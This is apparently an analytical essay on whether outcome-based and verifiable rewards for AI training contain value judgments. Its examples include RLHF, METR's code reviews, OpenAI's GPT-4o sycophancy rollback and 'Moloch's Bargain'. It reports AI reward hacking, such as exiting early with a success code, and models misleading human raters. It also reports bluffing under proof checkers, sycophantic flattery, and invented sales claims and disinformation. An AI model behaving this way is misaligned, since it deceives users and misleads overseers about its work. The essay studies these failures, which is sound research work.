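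In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton prefer the word "grounded". They contrast grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an AI system's actions, with "human prejudgement", in which an expert approves an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They don't present grounded rewards as free of values. In their proposal, a user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and the system builds a reward from measures such as heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user is dissatisfied, the system can adjust the reward.

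"The Era of Experience" admits that its approach doesn't guarantee that the system will do what people want. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that Silver and Sutton are still far too confident that they know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey of training environments by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), comes closest to claiming neutrality. In a section on "objectivity scaling", they say it is necessary to "eliminate subjectivity" in feedback, because human evaluators are subjective and have limited knowledge, and AI judges may add their own biases.

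This aim is sensible for maths and code, but Huang and colleagues also discuss creative writing, medical consultation and policy making, where they see the lack of a single standard as a problem to overcome. Suppose two citizens disagree about whether their city should spend money on buses or parks. Better information could correct their mistakes about costs, but they might still want different things, and a reward that removed the disagreement would have to rank one preference above the other. Huang and colleagues may have meant something less ambitious, since they also describe the goal as reducing bias and making automated verifiers fairer.

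### The case against human raters

Researchers have good reasons to want rewards that don't depend on human ratings. One is that raters disagree. The raters OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. Under the usual formula for reward models, the blunt answer should score about 0.4 points higher, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) is about 0.6. If the developer hired a different hundred people and 60 of them preferred the gentle answer, that answer would score about 0.4 points higher instead, and training would push the model the other way. In either case, the 40 people in the minority would get a model that suits the other 60. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects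 that training on average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between people.

Language models also learn to exploit reward models. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that developers couldn't run RLHF for long before this happened. He called the reward model "just a vibe check", because it gives high scores to answers that raters seem to like, whether or not those answers solve the problem.

Models can fool the raters too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading and programming problems. RLHF didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

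Silver and Sutton add that a system trained on ratings can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. This is a little too strong, because people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had. But systems that learned from outcomes have gone well beyond human examples. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, far more than people could have rated.

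The evidence that models exploit and fool raters is about accuracy. Wen and colleagues needed problems with known correct answers to show that people had accepted wrong ones. When people prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one, there is no correct answer to check their preference against.

### From independence to neutrality

The contrast between ratings and checks can easily lead to the following argument, although none of these researchers states it in full:

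1. A rating depends on who gives it.
2. The result of an automatic check does not depend on who runs it.
3. So the check is objective.
4. So a reward based on the check contains no value judgment.

The third step is correct if "objective" means agreed or rule-bound. The fourth step is correct only if "objective" means value-free, and the premises don't support that meaning. Suppose an online shop rewards its AI assistant for never naming a rival's product. A program can check this by searching each reply for names on a list, and the result will be the same whoever runs it. But the reward puts the shop's profits ahead of the interests of customers who would be better off buying elsewhere.

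The argument would also show that RLHF is free of value judgment, because a finished reward model is a program that, with fixed settings, gives an answer the same score whoever runs it. Someone who thinks checks are more neutral could fairly reply that the reward model learned its standards from people's opinions. But if the source of the standards matters for a reward model, it also matters for a software test or an answer key.

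### Three kinds of outcome

Researchers use "outcome" for results that depend on people to very different degrees.

| Kind of outcome | Example | Source of the standard | Could different people change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal check | A proof follows from the axioms | Rules of logic | No, once the statement and axioms are fixed |
| Test or answer key | Software passes its tests | Whoever wrote the tests | Yes, by writing different tests |
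| Record of behaviour | A customer buys a phone | The customer's wants and circumstances | Yes, by making different choices |

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can measure the large hexagon and confirm that the small ones fit inside it, and nobody's opinion affects the result. The check is neutral, as with a proof checker, but that doesn't show that the problem is worth solving.

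*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which studies how to train models without an answer key, describes the usual reward as one that "uses human-annotated answers". The model gets 1 if its final answer exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise. These keys take work to make and can contain mistakes. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with limited data, says that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically relies on "trustworthy ground-truth answers", and includes methods for training when some answers are missing or unreliable.

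An answer key for arithmetic can be as neutral as a proof checker, because anyone who writes it should put down the same numbers. Software tests depend more on the writer's judgment. A booking website could pass every test and still be useless to a blind customer if the programmer tested whether it takes payments but not whether it works with a screen reader.

Researchers also tend to leave out whatever they can't check. *BV-Blend* selected 45,000 maths problems from a collection of about 94,000, partly by removing those whose final answers a program couldn't verify. This probably does little harm in maths. A developer who did the same with medical questions might keep those about drug doses and drop those about whether to continue a painful treatment.

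When there is no answer key, some developers reward agreement among a model's answers. In a method called majority voting, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer. If five of eight attempts give 12 and the right answer is 15, training rewards those five wrong attempts. These rewards are objective in the sense that they follow a rule and anyone who runs the program will get the same ones, but they are not accurate.

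Other researchers try to extend verifiable rewards to tasks with no single right answer. *Writing-Zero* (2025) does this for writing. Its evaluation criteria give 9 or 10 points to a "highly useful" answer and 1 or 2 to a useless one. A person or an AI judge has to decide how useful the answer is before a program can add up the points.

Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded signals include profit, sales and likes, though a like is someone's opinion. They accept that grounded rewards can come from people, such as a user who says whether a cake was tasty. The timing of the judgment matters to them. An expert who reads the recipe has to guess how the cake will taste, while the user has eaten it. The user's report is better evidence than the expert's guess, but it is still human feedback.

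A purchase is also human feedback, even though nobody asked the customer for a rating. Suppose an assistant can recommend a cheap phone or an expensive one and receives a reward for each sale. If students mostly buy the cheap phone and lawyers mostly buy the expensive one, the assistant will learn to recommend different phones depending on which group it serves. Everyone who counts the sales will get the same total, but that total depends on the customers, just as an average rating depends on the raters.

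Purchases may still be better evidence of what people want than ratings are, since customers have to spend money and may think harder than someone who clicks a button. But being more reliable evidence doesn't make a purchase free of the customer's values.

### Whether verifiable rewards can be gamed

Karpathy also claims that verifiable rewards are "non-gameable", but his own essay gives a reason to doubt this. He says he lost trust in AI benchmarks during 2025 because most of them are verifiable, so laboratories can train models on very similar problems. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he writes. Campbell made a similar complaint about schools that coach pupils for an exam.

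Models can also exploit the check itself. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that, during training on coding tasks, learned to end a program with a code that signalled success before all the tests had run. As with the exam scores in Texarkana, a pass was no longer good evidence, in this case that the program worked.

Combining several automatic scores gives a model more to exploit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training an AI agent to answer questions by searching for information. The reward was the sum of a score for correct answers and scores for things such as using sources, keeping costs down and not repeating searches. The total looked good during training, but the share of exactly right answers fell.

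Suppose, for example, that an agent answers 40% of questions correctly, receives a reward of 1 for each, and averages another 0.3 from the extra scores, for an average reward of 0.7. If it then searches more tidily but less thoroughly, its extra scores might rise to 0.6 while its correct answers fall to 30%. Its average reward would then be 0.9, so training would reinforce the change.

Verma's solution was to pay for the extras only when the answer was right:

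reward = *F* + *F* × sigmoid(*F*) × extras

Here *F* measures how well the answer matches the key, and sigmoid(*F*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*F*)). If *F* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer gets no reward and a right one gets 1 plus about 0.73 times the extras. Assuming the extras are the same for right and wrong answers, making the change lowers the agent's average reward from about 0.49 to 0.43, so the agent no longer benefits from it.

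Improving the extras can still come at the expense of correctness under this formula, although Verma says it can't. If the share of correct answers fell only to 35%, the average reward would rise to about 0.50. The formula makes trading correct answers for tidy searches less rewarding, but the developer still has to decide how much of that trade to allow.

Training a model with a checker that never accepts a bad proof can still teach it to bluff, according to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). In the paper's set-up, a model sees a statement and must either call it provable and give a proof, or call it unprovable and give a refutation that shows this. The checker verifies whether a proof is valid, but a rejection doesn't show whether the model failed to prove something provable or was bluffing about something unprovable. A reward based only on the checker must therefore be the same in both cases.

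Suppose a developer pays 1 for a valid proof or refutation, 0.2 for a rejected proof, to encourage the model to try, and nothing for a rejected refutation. Faced with an unprovable statement, a model whose refutations are valid with probability *p* can expect

- *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* for correctly calling it unprovable
- 0.2 for claiming that it is provable

Bluffing is therefore worthwhile whenever *p* is below 0.2. The developer could prevent this by giving no reward for rejected proofs, but this would also remove the incentive for honest attempts at provable statements.

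A better verifier does help. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested how much a system really improves when it optimises for an imperfect verifier. On 76% of 120 tasks, the system improved less than the paper's theory predicted. But with a strong verifier, real performance kept rising with the search budget, from 0.056 to 0.357 at the largest budget tested. The researchers had not expected this, and the paper concluded that a stronger verifier had "bought real robustness, not merely delay".

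Verma similarly rates the gameability of final-answer checks and tests as "low", and thinks learned scorers are easier to exploit. So Karpathy seems right that verifiable rewards usually withstand more training than reward models, but "non-gameable" is too strong for most verifiable rewards. And like the cost-of-living index, a reward can be hard to game and still contain a value judgment.

### Other explanations for the language

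It isn't obvious why developers call these rewards objective when they could just call them cheap or accurate, and any explanation involves some interpretation.

Cost and speed help explain why developers use automatic checks, and would make them attractive even if nobody thought they were more objective. Karpathy says that RLVR offers "high capability/$", Huang and colleagues call human feedback slow and costly, and Wei's list includes both speed and scale. If a training run scores a million answers and a human rater needs two minutes for each, the rating would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work for one person.

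Some researchers use automatic scoring even though they say people are better judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls human annotation "the most rigorous quality signal", but says it isn't feasible for developers to collect enough of it throughout training. Its researchers instead used an AI judge as their reference. To check it, two of them scored answers from 24 randomly chosen points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

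Porter's account suggests another explanation, that people turn to rules when others distrust their judgment. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings has to choose the raters and tell them what to look for, so critics can accuse it of building in its own opinions. That accusation is harder to make about a score on a maths test. This may help explain how companies present their models to the public, but it fits the technical papers less well. In those papers, researchers mostly complain about cost, noise and exploitation, and hardly mention distrust from outsiders.

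The technical meaning of "objective" may also play a part. In machine learning, an objective is whatever a developer trains a system to maximise. Karpathy used the word in both this sense and the ordinary one in 2024, when he said that pleasing raters isn't the "actual" objective and then asked how anyone could give "an objective reward" for summarising an article. A reader could easily confuse the two senses and conclude that a well-defined objective must also be an objective standard.

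### Researchers who call metrics normative

Many people who work on AI already reject the idea that its metrics are neutral. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 and says they support the view that "no benchmark is neutral". People choose the tasks, data and scoring for an automated benchmark before the test runs without them. The same division between designing a metric and applying it exists for the unemployment rate.

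Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected studies that criticise benchmarks, so their review can't show how common this view is among AI researchers. They also say that many, if not most, papers proposing new benchmarks question few of the assumptions behind them.

LaCroix calls benchmarks "normative artefacts" because every metric includes a decision about what is good enough, which errors matter, and to whom. He bases this partly on Douglas's work on inductive risk. Like Douglas's argument, his claim is most convincing for benchmarks that people use to make decisions, such as whether to release a model.

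LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex goals, it is impossible in principle to measure how far a system falls short. He reasons that anyone with a reliable measure could use it to design a better training goal. But a measure can be reliable and still be too slow or expensive to train on. For example, a hospital could have three doctors each review the same 200 conversations between patients and an AI system, spending an hour on each. That would take 600 hours, which is feasible for an occasional audit but not for rewarding millions of answers. The doctors would still have to agree on what good advice is, so the audit would involve value judgments, but it could reveal problems that the training reward had missed.

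He agrees with supporters of verifiable rewards more than his language suggests. He thinks AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because its goal was narrow and easy to state formally. Karpathy likewise says that language models improve most in areas close to problems a program can check. Neither observation gives developers much reason to expect the same success from a reward for good health advice, since people may disagree about what the advice should achieve.

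## What value judgments outcome rewards for AI contain

People disagree about ordinary commercial goals as well as health advice. A developer who rewards an AI system for its results has to choose which results to count, and the choice serves some people better than others. The table describes six outcomes a developer might reward.

| Outcome | What it counts | Whose interest it follows most closely | Something it omits |
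|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Attempts that pass a check | Whoever set the task | Qualities that nobody wrote a check for |
| Approval | Answers that users rate well | The user at the moment of rating | What happens to the user later |
| Retention | Users who come back | The company, and users who find the product useful | People who got what they needed and left |
| Engagement | Clicks, replies and shares | The platform and its advertisers | Whether people are glad they saw something |
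| Sales or votes | The choices people make | The seller or candidate | Whether the choice rested on true claims |
| Revenue | Money from customers | The company's owners | People who can't pay |

An omission can come from bad measurement or from a disagreement about values. Suppose a delivery company rewards its route-planning AI for parcels that arrive on time. If drivers mark parcels as delivered before they reach the door, the on-time figure is wrong by the company's own standard, and anyone who wants punctual deliveries would want to correct it. If the AI sends vans down a street full of children because it is quicker, the figure may be accurate, but the company and the residents disagree about how much the few minutes saved are worth.

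### Completed tasks

In software, a task usually counts as complete when the code passes its tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared this standard with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, the model passed all the tests that the projects' programmers had written. METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and one still didn't do its main job properly. The researchers estimated that these four each needed another 26 minutes of work on average.

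Four changes are too few to give reliable percentages, and the researchers did the reviewing themselves. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improves on both points. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project.) METR paid four maintainers, who decide what goes into three well-known projects, to review 296 changes from five AI models. It didn't tell them whether a change came from an AI or a person. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

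That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. The average gap between test scores and acceptance was 35 percentage points before this adjustment and 24 after it.

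Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, or broke other code. Tests are supposed to catch these problems, so these were failures of measurement. Other changes worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. The person who reported the bug may not care about that, but the maintainers will have to read and repair the code for years.

How much tidiness matters depends on who will use the code. METR notes that the two projects in its 2025 study were large and mature, with unusually high standards that much other software doesn't need. Someone who will run a script only once may just want code that passes its tests. But a developer who rewards only passing tests when training a model for shared projects puts people who want a quick fix ahead of those who maintain the code.

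Neither study shows that AI can't meet maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt and no feedback. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do much better. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the code quality problems.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often wrote the tests to check one particular change, so a different solution may fail even if it works. This is simply bad measurement, since nobody wants a working solution to fail for being different.

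Developers also choose which tasks to include. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an AI agent that operates computers through their screens. A validation function labels each recorded attempt 1 or 0, and the developers use the attempts labelled 1 as examples of good work in later training. To collect demonstrations from people, they selected websites and programs by industry coverage, user engagement and market penetration. This is a sensible way to help many users, but a curator who relies on an obscure program for cataloguing beetles will probably get less from the agent, even if every label is correct.

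Developers sometimes add a reward for something that the check for correct answers leaves out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding correct answers. The model's reasoning tended to mix languages, so the developers added a language-consistency reward directly to the accuracy reward. The new reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The model's performance fell slightly, but people found its reasoning easier to read.

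Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right and writes 70% of its words in the target language, for an average reward of 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. If accuracy falls to 79% and the share of words in the target language rises to 95%, the average reward rises to 1.74, so training favours the change. Even if both quantities are measured accurately, the developer still has to decide whether more readable reasoning is worth one more wrong answer in every hundred. A teacher who wants to show students each step would probably say yes, while an engineer who needs only the final figure would have no reason to.

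Other tasks have no automatic check. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a product or animating a video. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The index counts a job as complete only if the evaluators approve of it.

This is still better evidence than a quick rating, because the evaluators can compare the AI's work with a finished piece that someone was paid to produce. But the work is judged by whether the client would have been happy with it, so an advertisement that annoys everyone who sees it could count as a success.

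### Approval and return visits

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with a rubric for health advice, the result depended on how heavily each reward was weighted as well as on what was rewarded.

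The New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the update, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on some of its users. One, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

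OpenAI released HH anyway. It described the decision as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and said that releasing the update was "the wrong call". The word "subjective" doesn't distinguish them well, because the users' ratings were opinions too. There were many more user ratings, which made their average a more reliable measure of what users liked, but asking more people whether they like an answer does little to show whether it is good for them.

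Return visits look less like opinions because they are something people do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to them because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is fair, since people soon abandon a tool that doesn't work. But an AI tutor that does a girl's homework every evening for a year would have far better retention than one that teaches her to solve quadratic equations in three days, after which she doesn't need it.

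OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, but it does mean a developer can't treat frequent use as a sign that someone is doing well.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway, and HH was available for only a few days. But the reporters say the version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. The company kept it because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

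Part of the problem was bad measurement. OpenAI wanted the ratings to show which answers were good, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that praise them. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

A longer time horizon would catch some of the harm. A man who enjoys hearing that his business idea is brilliant may feel differently after losing his savings. But a longer horizon wouldn't help OpenAI decide what to do about someone who stays happy with a flattering companion for years. People disagree about whether a company should offer that. OpenAI's staff already did in 2020, when the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot friends. Some employees thought this was risky for vulnerable users, while others thought adults should be free to do what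 they wanted.

The disagreement came back after August 2025, when OpenAI released a model that outside experts judged safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A drop in daily users could mean the product had got worse, or that some people had stopped depending on it.

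User feedback also played a large role in training GPT-4o before the update. ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had trained the model on people's choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called for "better use of user signals".

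Even the number of users can be hard to establish. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to an OpenAI study in which the company acknowledges that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates. Removing the duplicates would make the count more accurate, but it still wouldn't show whether another visit was good for the visitor.

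### Engagement on Twitter

Social media companies trained their ranking systems on people's behaviour long before chatbots became popular. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues tested how well this served Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely a user was to respond, for instance by liking or sharing them. The researchers compared the tweets it selected for each participant with the latest tweets from accounts the participant followed, and asked participants what they thought of both.

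The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Participants said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They also didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

If Twitter used engagement to stand for what its users wanted to see, engagement was a poor proxy for political content. Measuring every click correctly would not fix this, because people respond to things they would rather not have seen. But a platform that sells advertising may want the clicks themselves, and then engagement measures its target well. In that case, the problem with the ranking is that the company's interest differs from its users'.

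Asking people what they want doesn't settle the matter either. Someone may say she wants serious news and then spend the evening reading celebrity gossip. A developer who trusts her clicks and one who trusts her answer disagree about which of her preferences deserves respect, and more data on her clicks and answers would not show who is right. Satisfying even a genuine preference can also harm other people, for example by showing more hostile tweets about immigrants to a user who enjoys them.

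### Sales and votes

An AI system that earns a reward for each sale or vote has the same incentive to mislead as salespeople and politicians. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, would learn from this incentive. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

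For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who each commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments. Another AI, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems such as false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

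| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

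The flagged messages contain misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The trade-off looks larger and neater in the paper's abstract, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is measured in points above an even split, so simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch in about 56% of contests. The 14.0% is a relative rise, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the one that increased it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract combines one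 model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

The underlying pattern is still worrying, especially for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. El and Zou checked two models for five kinds of problem, and nine of the ten combinations got worse, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. But the result depends partly on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, while disinformation in elections didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

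Using simulated customers is a limitation, because a real customer might know what the watch case is made of or return the watch. El and Zou therefore also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the result with simulated customers. This shows that the model had become more persuasive to people, but nobody in the test spent any money, and the result doesn't show that the model's false claims were the reason.

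If the number of sales is meant to show how well a product suits its customers, the silicone claim made it inaccurate, because some people bought a case they wouldn't have wanted had they known the facts. If the number is meant to show how well the seller is doing, it is accurate, and the problem is what the seller was willing to do to raise it.

Rewarding an AI for winning votes involves a harder judgment, because people disagree about what counts as misleading a voter. El and Zou treat populist language as a sign of misalignment. They accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling, but object that it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people. A voter who thinks the institutions deserve distrust could reasonably reject this objection. An invented death toll is wrong whatever one's politics, but whether the elite deserves criticism is part of what voters are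 deciding, so a developer who penalises speeches against the elite takes a political position. Rewarding votes without penalising anything is also a value judgment, because it accepts whatever rhetoric wins.

### Revenue

In September 2026, Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*Scoop*, 2026). Nine days later, Mills gave a figure of $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The figures differed because the first counted sales through partners in full and the second did not.

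Suppose a customer pays a cloud computing company $100 to use an AI developer's models, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report $100 of sales or $80 of income, and both are true if clearly labeled. The choice is mostly a matter of convention, but it leads to bad measurement when an investor compares one company's $100 with another's $80 and concludes that the first is doing better.

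The convention would matter more if it determined an AI's reward. An AI sales agent might be able to sell a product directly for $90 or through a partner for $100, of which the company receives $80. If the reward counted the full $100, the agent would learn to send customers to the partner, and the company would receive $10 less on each sale. Everyone at the company would agree that this was a mistake.

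People might also disagree about what revenue leaves out. A subscriber who pays $200 a month counts ten times as much as one who pays $20, and someone on a free plan counts for nothing, though she may get more from the product than either. A customer who has forgotten to cancel brings in as much as one who would hate to lose the service. These aren't errors for an owner who wants income, but they are serious errors for anyone who uses revenue to judge how much good a product does, and they all favour people with money to spend.

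### Repairing an omission

Supporters of outcome-based training can point out that human raters miss things too. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, they accepted faulty programs. METR also asked maintainers to review a small set of AI changes, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. Failing the tests was therefore good evidence that a change was bad, though passing them was much weaker evidence that it was good.

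Real use can also reveal harm that nobody predicted. OpenAI's early evaluations of its April update looked good, but the company noticed the problem after about two days of monitoring how people used the update and what they said. In health care, patients' recorded illnesses revealed the bias in an algorithm trained to predict cost.

A developer who discovers an omission can often fix it. For example, a shop could count only sales that customers don't return within 30 days. If a dishonest pitch sells 100 watch cases and 20 come back, while an honest pitch sells 90 and 5 come back, the honest pitch scores higher, 85 to 80. This corrects the measurement without requiring anyone to give up a goal, at least for claims that buyers can check and products expensive enough to be worth returning.

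Another repair is to subtract a penalty for each misleading message. Suppose the seller of the watch case thinks that one misleading pitch is as bad as *k* lost sales. Treating each contest won as a sale, and using the results for Llama above, the scores per hundred pitches are

- Trained model: 55.9 − 2.60*k*
- Untrained model: 44.1 − 2.28*k*

The trained model scores higher unless *k* is above about 37. For Qwen's social media posts, the threshold is about 5, because disinformation rose much more. Somebody has to choose *k*, and the experiment doesn't show how many sales an honest pitch is worth.

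A developer can avoid that exchange rate by setting a limit instead. A limit of 2.5% misleading pitches would rule out the trained Llama model but not the untrained one, while a limit of 3% would allow both. American consumer law is stricter and prohibits deceptive sales practices however profitable they are. A seller trying to follow the law still has to rely on an imperfect check. In El and Zou's validation, the AI checker missed four of the ten messages that people thought encouraged unsafe behaviour.

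Companies also decide where to impose limits. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell things or attract attention. There may be good reasons to treat elections differently, but they depend on how much harm a society should tolerate in each area.

Using a second metric can create new problems. Milli and colleagues explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile material, but it could also have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. Whether someone would switch to the new ranking depends partly on whether they worry more about hostility or about isolation from other views.

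After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. These changes would probably have stopped HH. But to write a sycophancy test, OpenAI has to decide when encouragement becomes flattery. A student terrified of an exam may need to hear that she will do well, while a man about to put his savings into a soggy cereal café may need a warning that the business will fail.
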